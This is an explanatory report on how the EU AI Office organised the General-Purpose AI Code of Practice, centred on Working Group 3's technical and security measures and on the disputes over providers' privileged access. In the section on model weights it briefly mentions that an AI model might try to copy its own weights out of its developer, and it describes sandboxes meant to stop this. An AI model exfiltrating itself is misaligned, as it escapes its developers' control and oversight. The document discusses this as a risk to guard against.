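# The EU AI Office's role in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice and its Working Group 3

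## What the AI Act asks of the AI Office

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that companies can follow to show they meet the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. Thirteen unpaid independent experts, known as the Chairs and Vice-Chairs, wrote the text. They drew on comments from the Plenary, an online assembly of nearly 1,000 participants with four working groups. Working Group 3, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, dealt with technical measures to reduce the most serious risks.

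The European AI Office, which is part of the Commission, set up and ran this process, and now supervises the companies that signed. Its task comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, in force since 1 August 2024. Under the Act, the Office's job is to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice, which is different from writing them. How much discretion this gives the Office depends on the Code's purpose, which in turn depends on what the Act requires of companies.

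### Which models and which companies

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently and can be built into many different products. A recruitment tool that runs on a language model is legally separate from the model. It is an "AI system", and other parts of the Act govern it. The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest to Participate in the Drawing-up* of 30 July 2024, which invited people to take part in the drafting, gave a rule of thumb that a general-purpose model has at least a billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and is trained on a large amount of data. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Commission's guidelines now instead count a model if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and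 it can generate language. A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step on decimal numbers, so the figure measures how much computing went into the model.

A provider is the person, company or public body that develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. This applies wherever the provider is based, so an American laboratory that sells access to its model in the EU is a provider.

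The Act uses "systemic risk" for risks that come with the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the many products built on one model. These risks may harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because systemic risk cannot be measured directly, the Act uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the figure for an ordinary general-purpose model. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria such as the number of users and the model's level of autonomy.

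The threshold dates from 2023 and is outdated. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably cross it within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, the article said, but the Commission had not committed to one. The European Commission lists the threshold as under review. Moving it would change how many companies need the part of the Code that Working Group 3 helped to shape.

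### The duties, and why they needed a code

Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model. As the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out, a provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
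- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including respect for rightsholders who have opted out of text and data mining;
- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, on a template that the AI Office provides.

Providers of free and open-source models escape the first two duties, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the further requirement to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Providers must also track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Working Group 3 deals with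 the duties to mitigate systemic risks and to secure the model and its infrastructure.

These obligations are aims more than instructions. Article 55 requires companies to mitigate systemic risks, but it does not specify which risks to look for, how much testing is enough, or how strong security must be to prevent theft of the model. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, calls the obligations "high-level" and points out that companies could meet them by different technical means. There are good reasons to write a law on a fast-moving technology this way, but someone then has to supply the detail.

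In EU product law, companies usually demonstrate compliance by following harmonised standards, which are technical norms that European standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. There were none for general-purpose models. Marcelin and Apraxine expected them "in a few years", but the duties applied from 2 August 2025. The Code fills this gap because Article 53(4) lets providers rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance "until a harmonised standard is published". Article 55(2), as reproduced in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, repeats the rule for models with systemic risk.

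The Code has a weaker legal effect than the harmonised standard it stands in for. A provider that complies with a harmonised standard gets a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities start by assuming that it meets the legal duties the standard covers. Following the Code gives a provider a recognised way to argue that it complies, but the Commission can still find that it does not. The European Parliament and Council made this explicit in July 2026 in the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the AI Act. Its recital 41 describes codes of practice as having "limited legal effect" and notes that they "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

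Providers do not have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance". Meta, which refused to sign according to Marcelin and Apraxine, has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as a signatory with similar models. The Code is therefore voluntary in a qualified sense, since a company that declines it loses a ready-made way to prove compliance and must present its own proof to the same regulator.

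### Article 56, step by step

The rules on making a code are in Article 56. Its first paragraph, in the text of the Future of Life Institute's *Article 56*, gives the AI Office the task: it "shall encourage and facilitate the drawing up of codes of practice at Union level". The second brings in the AI Board, a body of representatives of the 27 Member States. Office and Board together "shall aim to ensure" that a code covers at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. Four issues must be among the contents:

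- how providers keep their documentation up to date;
- how detailed the summary of training content should be;
- what types of systemic risk exist and where they come from;
- how providers should assess and manage those risks, in proportion to their severity and probability.

Paragraph 3 sets out two levels of involvement. The Office "may invite" all providers of general-purpose AI models, and national authorities, "to participate in the drawing-up", while civil society organisations, industry, academia, downstream companies and independent experts "may support the process". This distinction later mattered in arguments about providers' separate meetings with the Chairs. Even providers have no right to participate under this paragraph, because the Office may invite them but does not have to.

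Under paragraph 4, the Office and the Board should ensure that a code states clear objectives and contains commitments or measures, with performance indicators where appropriate. Under paragraph 5, the Office should ensure that participants report regularly on how they implement those commitments or measures, and larger companies can face heavier reporting requirements. Paragraph 7 allows the Office to invite providers to sign the code, though providers whose models carry no systemic risk may commit only to the Article 53 duties. Under paragraph 8, the Office should encourage later revisions of the code, particularly as standards emerge.

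Paragraph 6, which sets out who assesses a code, has changed since the Code was published. In the original version, the Office and the Board together assessed whether a code covered the duties and published their finding. The Commission could then "approve" the code and give it "general validity" across the EU through an implementing act, a binding measure that a committee of Member State experts can block. The amended paragraph, available on the EU's law database EUR-Lex, has applied since 27 July 2026. It gives the assessment to the Commission alone, which must take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion. The amendment also removed the power to approve codes, on the ground that a text with such limited legal effect did not need it.

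The repair is not perfectly tidy. Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code, although the approval procedure no longer exists. Recital 41 closes the gap by explaining that providers should be able to rely on codes that have passed the adequacy assessment. (It cites Article 54(2) for this, where it seems to mean 55(2).)

Paragraph 9 required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025. If no code was finished by 2 August 2025, or if the Office found it inadequate, the Commission "may provide" common rules by implementing act. One passage of the Office's call said that the Commission "will provide" such rules if the Code fell short, though the law leaves that choice to the Commission. Either way, everyone involved knew that the likely alternative to an acceptable code was a set of rules the Commission would write without them.

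Article 56 does not specify who should write the code. It mentions independent experts once, in the list of those who may support the process, and recital 116, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 116*, refers only to the Office consulting experts "where appropriate". The idea that a small panel of outside experts should draft the code comes from the Office's call. The Office therefore partly chose its own role as a facilitator that does not write the text. The Act would have allowed other arrangements, including one in which the providers drafted the text themselves.

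| Function | Who holds it | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Appoints the drafters | AI Office | The Office's call of July 2024 |
| Writes the text | Chairs and Vice-Chairs | The Office's call |
| Comments on drafts | The Plenary; providers also meet the Chairs in separate workshops | Article 56(3) and the Office's call |
| Judges adequacy | In 2025, AI Office and AI Board; since 27 July 2026, the Commission, with the Board giving an opinion | Article 56(6) |
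| Approves by implementing act | Until July 2026, the Commission had the option; now nobody | Article 56(6), old version |
| Enforces the duties | The Commission, acting through the AI Office | Article 88 |

The AI Office is legally part of the Commission, although the table lists them separately. Article 3(47) defines the Office as a "function" of the Commission and adds that references to the Office "shall be construed as references to the Commission". The Office has no legal personality of its own under the Act, and its decisions on providers are the Commission's decisions. Recital 31 of the 2026 amendment confirms that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose AI models. The same institution therefore convened the drafters, assesses the Code they produced and enforces the law behind it. The only outside check that Article 56 built into the adequacy assessment was the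 Board, which decided jointly until July 2026 and now advises.

### What a facilitator can do without writing

In the call, the European AI Office said that it "oversees and facilitates the entire drafting process". Overseeing the process is a larger role than the Act's verbs suggest.

The Office's most obvious means of influence was its choice of the Chairs. It selected them from volunteers using its own interpretation of three criteria (expertise, ability to do the job and independence), and no other institution had to agree. The choice of drafters mattered a great deal because the Plenary did not vote and no rule required the drafters to follow the majority of comments.

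The Office also decided what each group would discuss. Article 55 sets out the duties on systemic risk in a single list, which the call split among three groups. Working Group 2 took risk identification and assessment, Working Group 3 took technical mitigation, and Working Group 4 took companies' internal governance. Working Group 3's remit was "relevant technical risk mitigation measures", including cybersecurity for the model and its infrastructure. Who inside a company must sign off a release was therefore outside the group's remit, even where the answer directly affected whether a technical safeguard would work.

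The split meant that Working Group 3 had to base its mitigation measures on a list of risks that it did not draw up. Working Group 2 was to detail this list, or taxonomy, "based on a proposal by the AI Office". The Chairs could depart from the proposal, but the Office still had an advantage because its list was the starting point from which others would argue for additions and deletions. It had a similar advantage in the public consultation that it launched alongside the call, where it put "targeted questions" to stakeholders, whose answers were to form the basis of the first draft.

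Under the call, the Office and its contractors were to work with the Chairs "to ensure consistency" once drafting began. The call does not define consistency. It could mean coherence between the working groups, which the call mentions elsewhere and which would be a matter of routine editing. But the final text was also meant to reflect the submissions as far as possible while "ensuring a convincing implementation of the legal framework". An official could cite that phrase when telling a Chair that a measure went further than the Act allows, and the advice would be hard to ignore because it came from the institution that would later assess the Code. The call gave the Office no power to amend a draft or veto a clause, but the Office may not have needed such a power to influence the text.

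On its March 2025 web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission called the Office's role "pivotal" because the Office coordinated discussions, documented outcomes and made sure that participants had the information they needed. This account leaves out the taxonomy and the remits, which did more than these tasks to determine what the drafters could put in the text.

The Commission can also issue its own guidance on what the Act means, separately from the Code. It kept some of the questions that matter most to companies for this guidance, including who counts as a provider, while the Chairs could write the Code's measures for providers. In March 2025, with the Code still in draft, the Commission announced that the Office would clarify what counts as a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the resulting guidelines give examples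 of who the provider is when several companies develop a model together, and of what counts as placing a model on the market. They also explain when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.

The Office wrote the template for the training summary itself. Article 56 lists the summary's level of detail among the issues for a code, but Article 53 assigns the template to the Office. The Office developed the template alongside the Code, took comments from the Code's participants, and let the Code add detail only above the template's minimum. Article 53 requires every provider to use the template, whereas following the Code is optional.

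## How the Office organised the drafting, and Working Group 3's part in it

The Office opened the process by publishing its call for participants on 30 July 2024, two days before the AI Act entered into force. Applicants had until 25 August, and the Office offered no pay. Organisations had to be listed in the Transparency Register, the EU's public list of groups that lobby its institutions.

### Who could take part

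The European AI Office's *Call for Expression of Interest* set different conditions for different types of applicant. Model providers needed existing or planned operations in the EU. A company with nothing on the EU market could qualify if it had released a model elsewhere and taken genuine steps towards, for example, appointing a legal representative in the EU. Industry associations and companies that build products on other firms' models had to meet a similar test and show a legitimate interest in the Code. Academics and independent experts needed only relevant expertise. They could live anywhere and took part as individuals rather than on behalf of their employers.

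Civil society and rightsholder groups faced the most conditions. They needed a presence in the EU, a legitimate interest, and evidence that they represented the people the Code would affect. The Office encouraged unrepresentative groups to work through a representative one. An American laboratory planning to enter the EU market could therefore take part more easily than an American campaign group monitoring that laboratory, unless the group could qualify as an expert organisation, which did not need an EU presence.

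The public consultation that ran alongside the call was open to anyone interested. It closed in September with 427 submissions.

### The Chairs

The kick-off Plenary took place online on 30 September 2024. The Office presented the first results of the consultation there, according to the European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The Commission also announced the thirteen Chairs and Vice-Chairs.

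Candidates had to declare their interests and have no financial or other interests that could affect their impartiality. They also had to be available for weekly work, with some intensive periods, until April 2025. When the European Commission announced the names, it also cited geographical diversity and gender balance as selection criteria, which the call had not mentioned. Under the call, one Chair was to coordinate all four groups, but the published list does not identify a coordinator.

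Yoshua Bengio, who chaired Working Group 3, is a professor at the Université de Montréal and shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. One of his Vice-Chairs, Daniel Privitera, runs the KIRA Center, an AI policy non-profit in Berlin, and was lead writer of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*. The other, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a doctoral researcher at Cambridge who had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute as a government adviser. He had earlier worked at Mila, the research institute Bengio founded. None of the three came from a company the Code would bind.

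### How a drafting round worked

The first draft came before any working group had discussed a text. The Chairs based it on the consultation and one workshop with model providers, according to a Commission notice reposted in The Internet of Things' *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*.

Once a draft was out, participants could comment in writing. For the first draft, they did so through the European Commission's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024), which asked for ratings and comments on each measure. The working groups also met online. According to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024), participants at these meetings gave their views aloud, put questions to the Chairs and answered the Chairs' questions in live polls. The Plenary then heard a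 summary.

The Chairs held separate workshops with providers and also reported to governments and the European Parliament. After the first draft, the Chairs met the AI Board's steering group on 27 November, the full Board on 10 December and a working group of the Parliament on 11 December. They then published the next draft, and the process repeated.

The dates below come from the drafts, the European Commission's notices and the timeline on its website, which the Commission marked as tentative.

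| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | 14 November 2024 | 19 December 2024 | 11 March 2025 |
| Working group meetings | 18–21 November | 13–17 January | Week of 17 March |
| Summary to the Plenary | 22 November | 27 January | 28 March |
| Deadline for written comments | 28 November | 15 January | 30 March |

In the first and third rounds, the Plenary heard the summary before the deadline for written comments, so the summary could not fully reflect those comments. Working Group 3 had the first slot in the January round, on Monday 13 January.

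The Chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft and had three weeks to write the second. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that where a passage had not changed, "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". A participant whose comment had no effect therefore could not tell whether the Chairs had rejected it or had not yet considered it. The second draft drew 336 submissions, and the Chairs took nearly eight weeks to produce the next one.

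### The delay

The schedule first slipped at the third draft, which the Commission had expected to publish in the week of 17 February but published three weeks later. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) still gave May as the date for the final Code, in line with the legal deadline of 2 May. The final text came out on 10 July, more than three months after the last written comments were due.

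Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported the delay in June without giving a cause. In all three drafts, the Chairs wrote that they would need more time for consultation and deliberation. Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, mentions "months of negotiations". The Chairs of the safety chapter referred to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" in a statement on publication, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. These remarks hint that the text was hard to agree on, but they are not an official explanation for the delay.

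### What became of Working Group 3's text

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) gave technical mitigation its own heading and three measures, which covered safeguards, safety reports, and decisions on whether to develop or release a model. The second draft kept the heading. In the third, the Chairs combined the work of Groups 2, 3 and 4 in one Safety and Security section with 16 commitments, which they cut to ten in the final chapter. The nine Chairs and Vice-Chairs of the three groups were jointly responsible for that chapter, so from March 2025 readers can no longer tell from the text alone which group wrote a passage. Working Group 3's subjects are still easy to find, mainly in Commitment 5 on safety and Commitment 6 on security.

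The Chairs explained some of the early changes in the second draft, including one that concerned the AI Office. Under the first draft, providers would state when a decision to release a model needed input or authorisation from outsiders "such as the AI Office". After feedback, the Chairs clarified that providers did not have to involve outsiders and only had to disclose whether they did.

Some respondents had also asked for more detail on the safety measures the Code required. The Chairs added a list of measures to consider instead of requiring a fixed set, which they thought could become outdated or even counterproductive. The final chapter gives eight examples, including filtering training data, monitoring a model's inputs and outputs, and giving access to vetted users first.

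### The example of model weights

The rule against theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters) changed more than once. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

Under the first draft, each provider would describe in its safety framework how it protected unreleased weights and the other material needed to train or use the model. Protection had to be proportionate to the risk, and could include access controls, security testing and screening for insider threats. The draft set no minimum level of protection. Instead, the Chairs asked in the draft which cybersecurity standards should apply.

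Five weeks later, the second draft committed providers to stopping "highly motivated and well-resourced non-state actors", including insiders, in line with the SL3 benchmark. SL3 belongs to a scale from RAND, an American research institute, on which higher levels mean protection against stronger attackers. The draft "encouraged" providers that expected attacks by states to aim for SL4 or above. It also listed specific methods, such as a register of every device that holds the weights, 256-bit encryption and background checks on staff, and suggested a performance indicator with a target of 100% of copies protected. The Chairs explained that respondents had wanted something more concrete, and wrote that they "anticipate feedback on this level of security mitigation".

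The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asked for "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent". The words "or equivalent" gave companies some room to use another scheme. The text became stricter in other ways. Providers now committed to reaching higher security levels under conditions set out in the detailed measures, whereas the second draft had only encouraged this. The Chairs also added AI systems to the list of possible insiders, since a model might try to copy its weights out of the company. They dropped performance indicators from the whole Code.

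The final text, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), no longer sets a fixed level. Providers commit to an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection", which is almost the wording of Article 55. Each provider sets its own "Security Goal", which states which attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover non-state outside attackers and insiders, and must take account of the model's current and expected capabilities. RAND's report is now cited only as an example of guidance that a provider can compare its security with when it reports to the AI Office.

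The final text also adds an exemption from the security commitment for any model that is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. This is presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing such a model. As openly available models improve, more older closed models will qualify.

The final version is weaker than the second draft in one respect: it no longer includes SL3, a published benchmark against which an official could have checked a company's security. The company now picks the target and the Office has to decide whether it is good enough, which is a harder judgement and gives the Office more discretion. Most of the second draft's methods are still there in an appendix, including the device register, the encryption and the background checks. The appendix also calls for sandboxes, which are isolated environments that make it harder for a model to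 copy itself out. A company can use different methods if they achieve the same objectives.

The public record contains a reason for only the first of these changes, the introduction of SL3, which the Chairs explained. The third draft's list of commitments has no comparable note on "or equivalent", and the final chapter gives no reason for dropping SL3. Legal caution may have played a part, since the new wording follows the Act closely and the Chairs had complained of legal constraints. So may pressure from industry, since Kroet reported that technology companies had found earlier drafts too restrictive. The third draft was the last one the Commission published before the final Code, so the Plenary had no public draft without SL3 to comment on.

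### What the Office's staff did

Much of the Office's work was administrative. Its staff checked applications, hosted the plenaries, published the drafts, ran the surveys and arranged for minutes of the provider workshops. But in the second draft, the Chairs also credited the Office with "organisational support and legal advice". This is the most direct evidence that officials advised on substance, because legal advice to drafters concerns what the text may contain. The corresponding list in the third draft omits the line, but that does not mean the advice stopped.

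The Chairs also depended on the Office for a basic assumption, that the safety chapter would apply to only a small number of companies. They had no control over that number, and warned in the second draft that they might have to change the chapter significantly if the assumption proved wrong. In the third draft, they wrote that information from the Office seemed to confirm it. They were less comfortable when the Code was published. In their statement, they put the number at 5 to 15 providers, recalled that they had "clearly and repeatedly" told the Office so, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would cross the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

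In the same statement, the Chairs called the Office's staff exceptional but said they were too few and worked from one urgent deadline to the next.

### The contractors and the complaint

The Office also hired outside help. In the call, it had described the contractors' work as "logistical and administrative", such as consolidating comments and coordinating participants. Kroet names three contractors: the French consultancy Wavestone, the Italian consultancy Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. She describes the contract more broadly than the Office did in the call, writing that it was looking for a pool of expertise to support the drafting.

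The difference matters because consolidating comments takes judgement. When 354 submissions arrive three weeks before the next draft is due, whoever condenses them affects which points the Chairs notice. There is no public evidence that a contractor used this position to favour anyone.

In June 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules they were helping to prepare. Wavestone had said in 2023 that it would work with Microsoft to bring the Copilot assistant to French companies, and it won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to the Accenture group, which earns substantial revenue from generative AI services. The complaint, as Kroet reports it, makes no such allegation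 against CEPS.

The Commission's tender terms barred "conflicting interests which may negatively affect the contract performance". The complainants considered a vested commercial interest reason enough to reject a bidder, but the terms also require that the interest could harm the work. Whether Wavestone's ties to Microsoft could have harmed it depends on what the firm did day to day. The risk was small if it only booked meetings, but greater if it summarised Microsoft's comments alongside those of its critics. The complainants did have a precedent in a 2020 case, in which the Ombudsman warned about giving policy contracts to companies with a stake in the market concerned.

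There is little sign that the Commission responded about the conflict of interest. The groups said it had not replied to their follow-up questions on the matter, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025). The Commission did deny the groups' separate claim that technology companies had better access to the drafting.

The outcome of the complaint is also unclear. The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* lists three open inquiries into AI in the EU administration that the Ombudsman described in spring 2026. One concerns possible gaps between the Code and the AI Act, for instance on reporting energy use, but none is about the consultancies. The Ombudsman may have rejected the complaint, closed it or dealt with it without a full inquiry.

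### What records exist

Existing documents could settle some of these questions. In December 2025, a researcher studying public participation in EU policy used the EU's access-to-documents rules to ask the Commission for records of the drafting. The correspondence indicates that there are about eight documents on how the project was run, including a contract, progress reports and a final report. They are the most likely place to find out what Wavestone and Intellera did.

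The Commission also holds the written comments. For the third draft there are roughly 158 general feedback forms and another 107 for Working Group 2. The correspondence gives no figure for Working Group 3. Comments on its text could show who objected to SL3 and why, but not how the Chairs weighed those objections or what legal advice the Office gave.

Getting the records has been slow. The Commission missed its extended deadline of 29 January 2026, and on 10 February it asked the researcher to narrow the request to 15 documents. The researcher replied that this limit had no specific basis in EU legislation or case law and would leave too little to study. The revised list still came to more than a thousand documents, though the researcher suggested ways to reduce the number.

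## The provider workshops and the dispute over access

Model providers took part in the Plenary but also met the Chairs separately. The Office promised them these workshops in July 2024, before it had chosen any Chairs. The European Commission explained in its announcement that providers were the "main addressees of the Code". Only they could sign it or would have to follow it. Article 56 partly supports this reasoning, since it allows providers a fuller part in the drafting than other participants, but it does not mention separate meetings, so the format was the Office's choice.

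The format also has a practical justification, because developers know which safeguards they can build and the Chairs needed that knowledge, particularly for Working Group 3's technical measures. But nobody outside the room can correct a company that exaggerates the cost or difficulty of a measure.

### How the workshops ran

The first workshop was on 23 October 2024. According to the plan in the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers in Code of Practice* (2024), it opened with a session for all four working groups, then split into two discussions. One covered risk assessment, technical mitigation and governance (Groups 2, 3 and 4), and the other covered transparency and copyright (Group 1). Working Group 3 therefore met providers jointly with Groups 2 and 4 from the start, months before the Chairs merged the three groups' texts.

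The Chairs led the discussions with guiding questions, which they could base on the providers' answers to the public consultation. Chatham House rules applied, so participants could use what they heard but could not reveal who had said it. To keep the rest of the Plenary informed, the Office promised to write "high-level meeting minutes" and share them with all participants.

The date mattered as much as the format, because providers talked to the Chairs three weeks before the first draft came out, while the working groups met only afterwards.

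| Provider workshops | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| First | 23 October 2024 | Preparation of the first draft |
| Second | Probably November or December 2024 | First draft |
| Third | Week of 20 January 2025 | Second draft |
| Fourth | Week of 24 March 2025 | Third draft |
| Final presentation | 2 July 2025 | Finished text |

The January and March dates come from the European Commission's tentative timeline. The timeline lists the March workshops as the fourth, which implies an earlier round on the first draft. In December the Commission confirmed that the Chairs had considered feedback from provider workshops when they wrote the second draft, but gave no date for those workshops.

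By the July workshop, the Office was seeking signatures as well as listening to views. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission to stage workshop in effort to push companies to sign*, cites an internal document that put the "benefits of signing the Code" on the agenda. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI model providers invited to key meeting on EU code of practice*, reported that the invited companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, would see the final version. The other participants had to wait only a day longer, until a joint closing event on 3 July listed by Frank (2025) in *GPAI launch 2 August 2025*. According to CADE's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*, the finished Code had copyright provisions that nobody had disclosed during the drafting.

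The Office does not appear to have published an attendance list. The best available source is *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory's April 2025 report on an investigation with LobbyControl. It describes a list of invited organisations, some of which may not have attended. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half the list, so it probably had just over 30 names. The invitees included Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, as well as Europe's Mistral AI and SiloAI.

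### What the other participants had

Everyone else relied on the working-group meetings, the plenaries and written comments. Officially, working-group participants could speak and put questions to the Chairs, but some told Corporate Europe Observatory that access was more restricted. They submitted questions in advance through Slido, an online tool where others could vote for them, and the Office normally took the top ten. They also said that there was no chat, that they could not unmute themselves, and that anyone who wanted to speak about a document had to apply for a slot, sometimes before the document was released.

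These accounts are compatible, since a meeting can allow questions and speeches without giving most of the audience a chance to speak. With hundreds of participants, some limits on speaking were unavoidable. It is less clear why participants could not have a full list of the others taking part. Nicole Pfister Fetz, secretary general of the European Writers' Council, asked for one and did not get it. She wrote down the names she saw on screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

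The minutes matter more, because the Office had offered them as the safeguard in exchange for closed meetings. It promised them in July and October 2024, and in December the Commission wrote that they "will be shared with all plenary participants". Sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that the minutes had not been shared by the time of the April report. The Office was more open when drafting its next code, on labelling AI-generated content. In November 2025 the Commission published minutes of the working-group meetings and a participant list.

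Civil society groups had long asked for a workshop of their own. When the third draft came out in March 2025, the European Commission announced that the Chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for downstream industry, meaning companies that build products on other firms' models. *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, confirms that the civil society workshop took place on 24 March. BEUC thanked the Chairs for the workshop and for their openness throughout. There seems to be no public confirmation that the downstream workshop happened.

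The civil society workshop took place in the same week as the providers' fourth round, six days before written comments closed. Dinah van der Geest of the rights group Article 19 told Corporate Europe Observatory that participants learned at the workshop that only minor changes were still possible. BEUC also acknowledged limited scope for substantial changes. Providers had already had three rounds, when the text was easier to change.

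The Chairs also held individual meetings, which were less one-sided. Alexander Peukert, a law professor who co-chaired the copyright work, published his appointments in Goethe University Frankfurt's *List of meetings held by Professor Peukert*. He discussed the second or third draft with OpenAI (twice), Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, but also with Getty Images, the German press agency (twice), music publishers, academics and the Open Future Foundation, a non-profit. The list covers only his meetings on copyright, so it does not show who the Chairs met about Working Group 3's measures.

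### The accusation of favouritism

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl based their investigation on interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous, and on lobby papers that companies had sent to governments. They concluded that large technology companies had "structural advantages" and had used them to weaken the Code. By their count, some 350 of the nearly 400 participating organisations had no access to the provider workshops.

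Google had made the opposite complaint in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025, saying that other stakeholders heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but numbers mattered little because the process had no votes. Influence depended on whether the Chairs heard an argument and found it persuasive, and providers had more opportunities to make their case. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the Office might have struck a compromise by including civil society, which the Act did not require, while giving providers direct access.

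The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Kroet, in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*, that no one had received "structural favouring" and that all participants had the same opportunity to engage "through the same channels". The second claim is wrong, because the Commission's own October notice had offered providers workshops with the Chairs in addition to the working-group meetings open to the whole Plenary. The Commission would have done better to defend the extra channel by pointing to the Act's wording than to deny that the channel existed.

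On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) made a different accusation. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, they wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired from the Commission, where he had been the director responsible for fundamental rights. Amin Oueslati works at The Future Society, a policy organisation that had taken part in the campaign against the third draft.

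Nemitz and Oueslati gave no company names, dates or documents for their claim of exclusive access to the text. One bilateral meeting from those weeks is on record, between Google's representatives and a member of the cabinet of Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, on 27 June. According to *Commission mulls offering companies signing AI Code compliance grace period* (Kroet, 2025), Google's representatives asked about extra time to comply, which concerns the Code's application more than its wording. Peukert's list shows him discussing the "final version" in late June only with the German, Italian and Finnish governments. The list does not refute Nemitz and Oueslati, who complained about the Commission, not the Chairs, but their claim still has no support beyond their own statement.

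Nemitz and Oueslati's explanation of the companies' leverage is more convincing. Some in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by the number of large companies that signed, so a company could extract concessions by threatening not to sign. Meta had announced in February, before the text was finished, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because at that time it could still have given the Code general validity without the companies' signatures.

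### What the companies objected to

The providers' main complaint was that the drafts went beyond the AI Act. Google set this out in its *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, which it sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, according to Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025), an entry in Germany's register of lobbying. Google argued that the second draft revived ideas that legislators had debated and rejected. Its examples included:

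- mandatory risk assessments by third parties, which it thought would create bottlenecks and expose intellectual property;
- copyright rules that could apply outside the EU;
- detailed disclosure of a model's parameters, computing infrastructure and energy use;
- performance indicators that would distract companies from actual safety work.

Members of the German parliament received a one-page version, *AI Act Code of Practice*, with the same charge of "scope creep".

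The third draft did not satisfy the industry. *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that the lobby group CCIA complained of threats to trade secrets and burdensome external assessments. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, thought the text somewhat better but objected that the Act does not require third-party assessments of a model before and after release.

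This kind of objection is legitimate, because the Code exists to spell out duties in the Act and the Chairs had no mandate to add new ones. Article 55 does not mention third parties, but that does not settle the point, because the article is so general that almost any specific measure goes beyond its wording. To show that a measure exceeds the Act, a company has to show that it could meet the duty properly without that measure.

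Concern about the Code's reach also came from outside the companies. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, argued that no legal rules of procedure governed the drafting and asked whether the Code might "reshape the AI Act". The contributor also complained that the European Parliament had no input, although the Chairs had presented their work to a parliamentary working group.

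### Whether access changed the text

The unequal access is beyond dispute, since the Office announced it in advance. To show that it changed the Code, one would need a record of what a company asked for, a matching change in the next draft, and some sign that the Chairs made the change because of the request.

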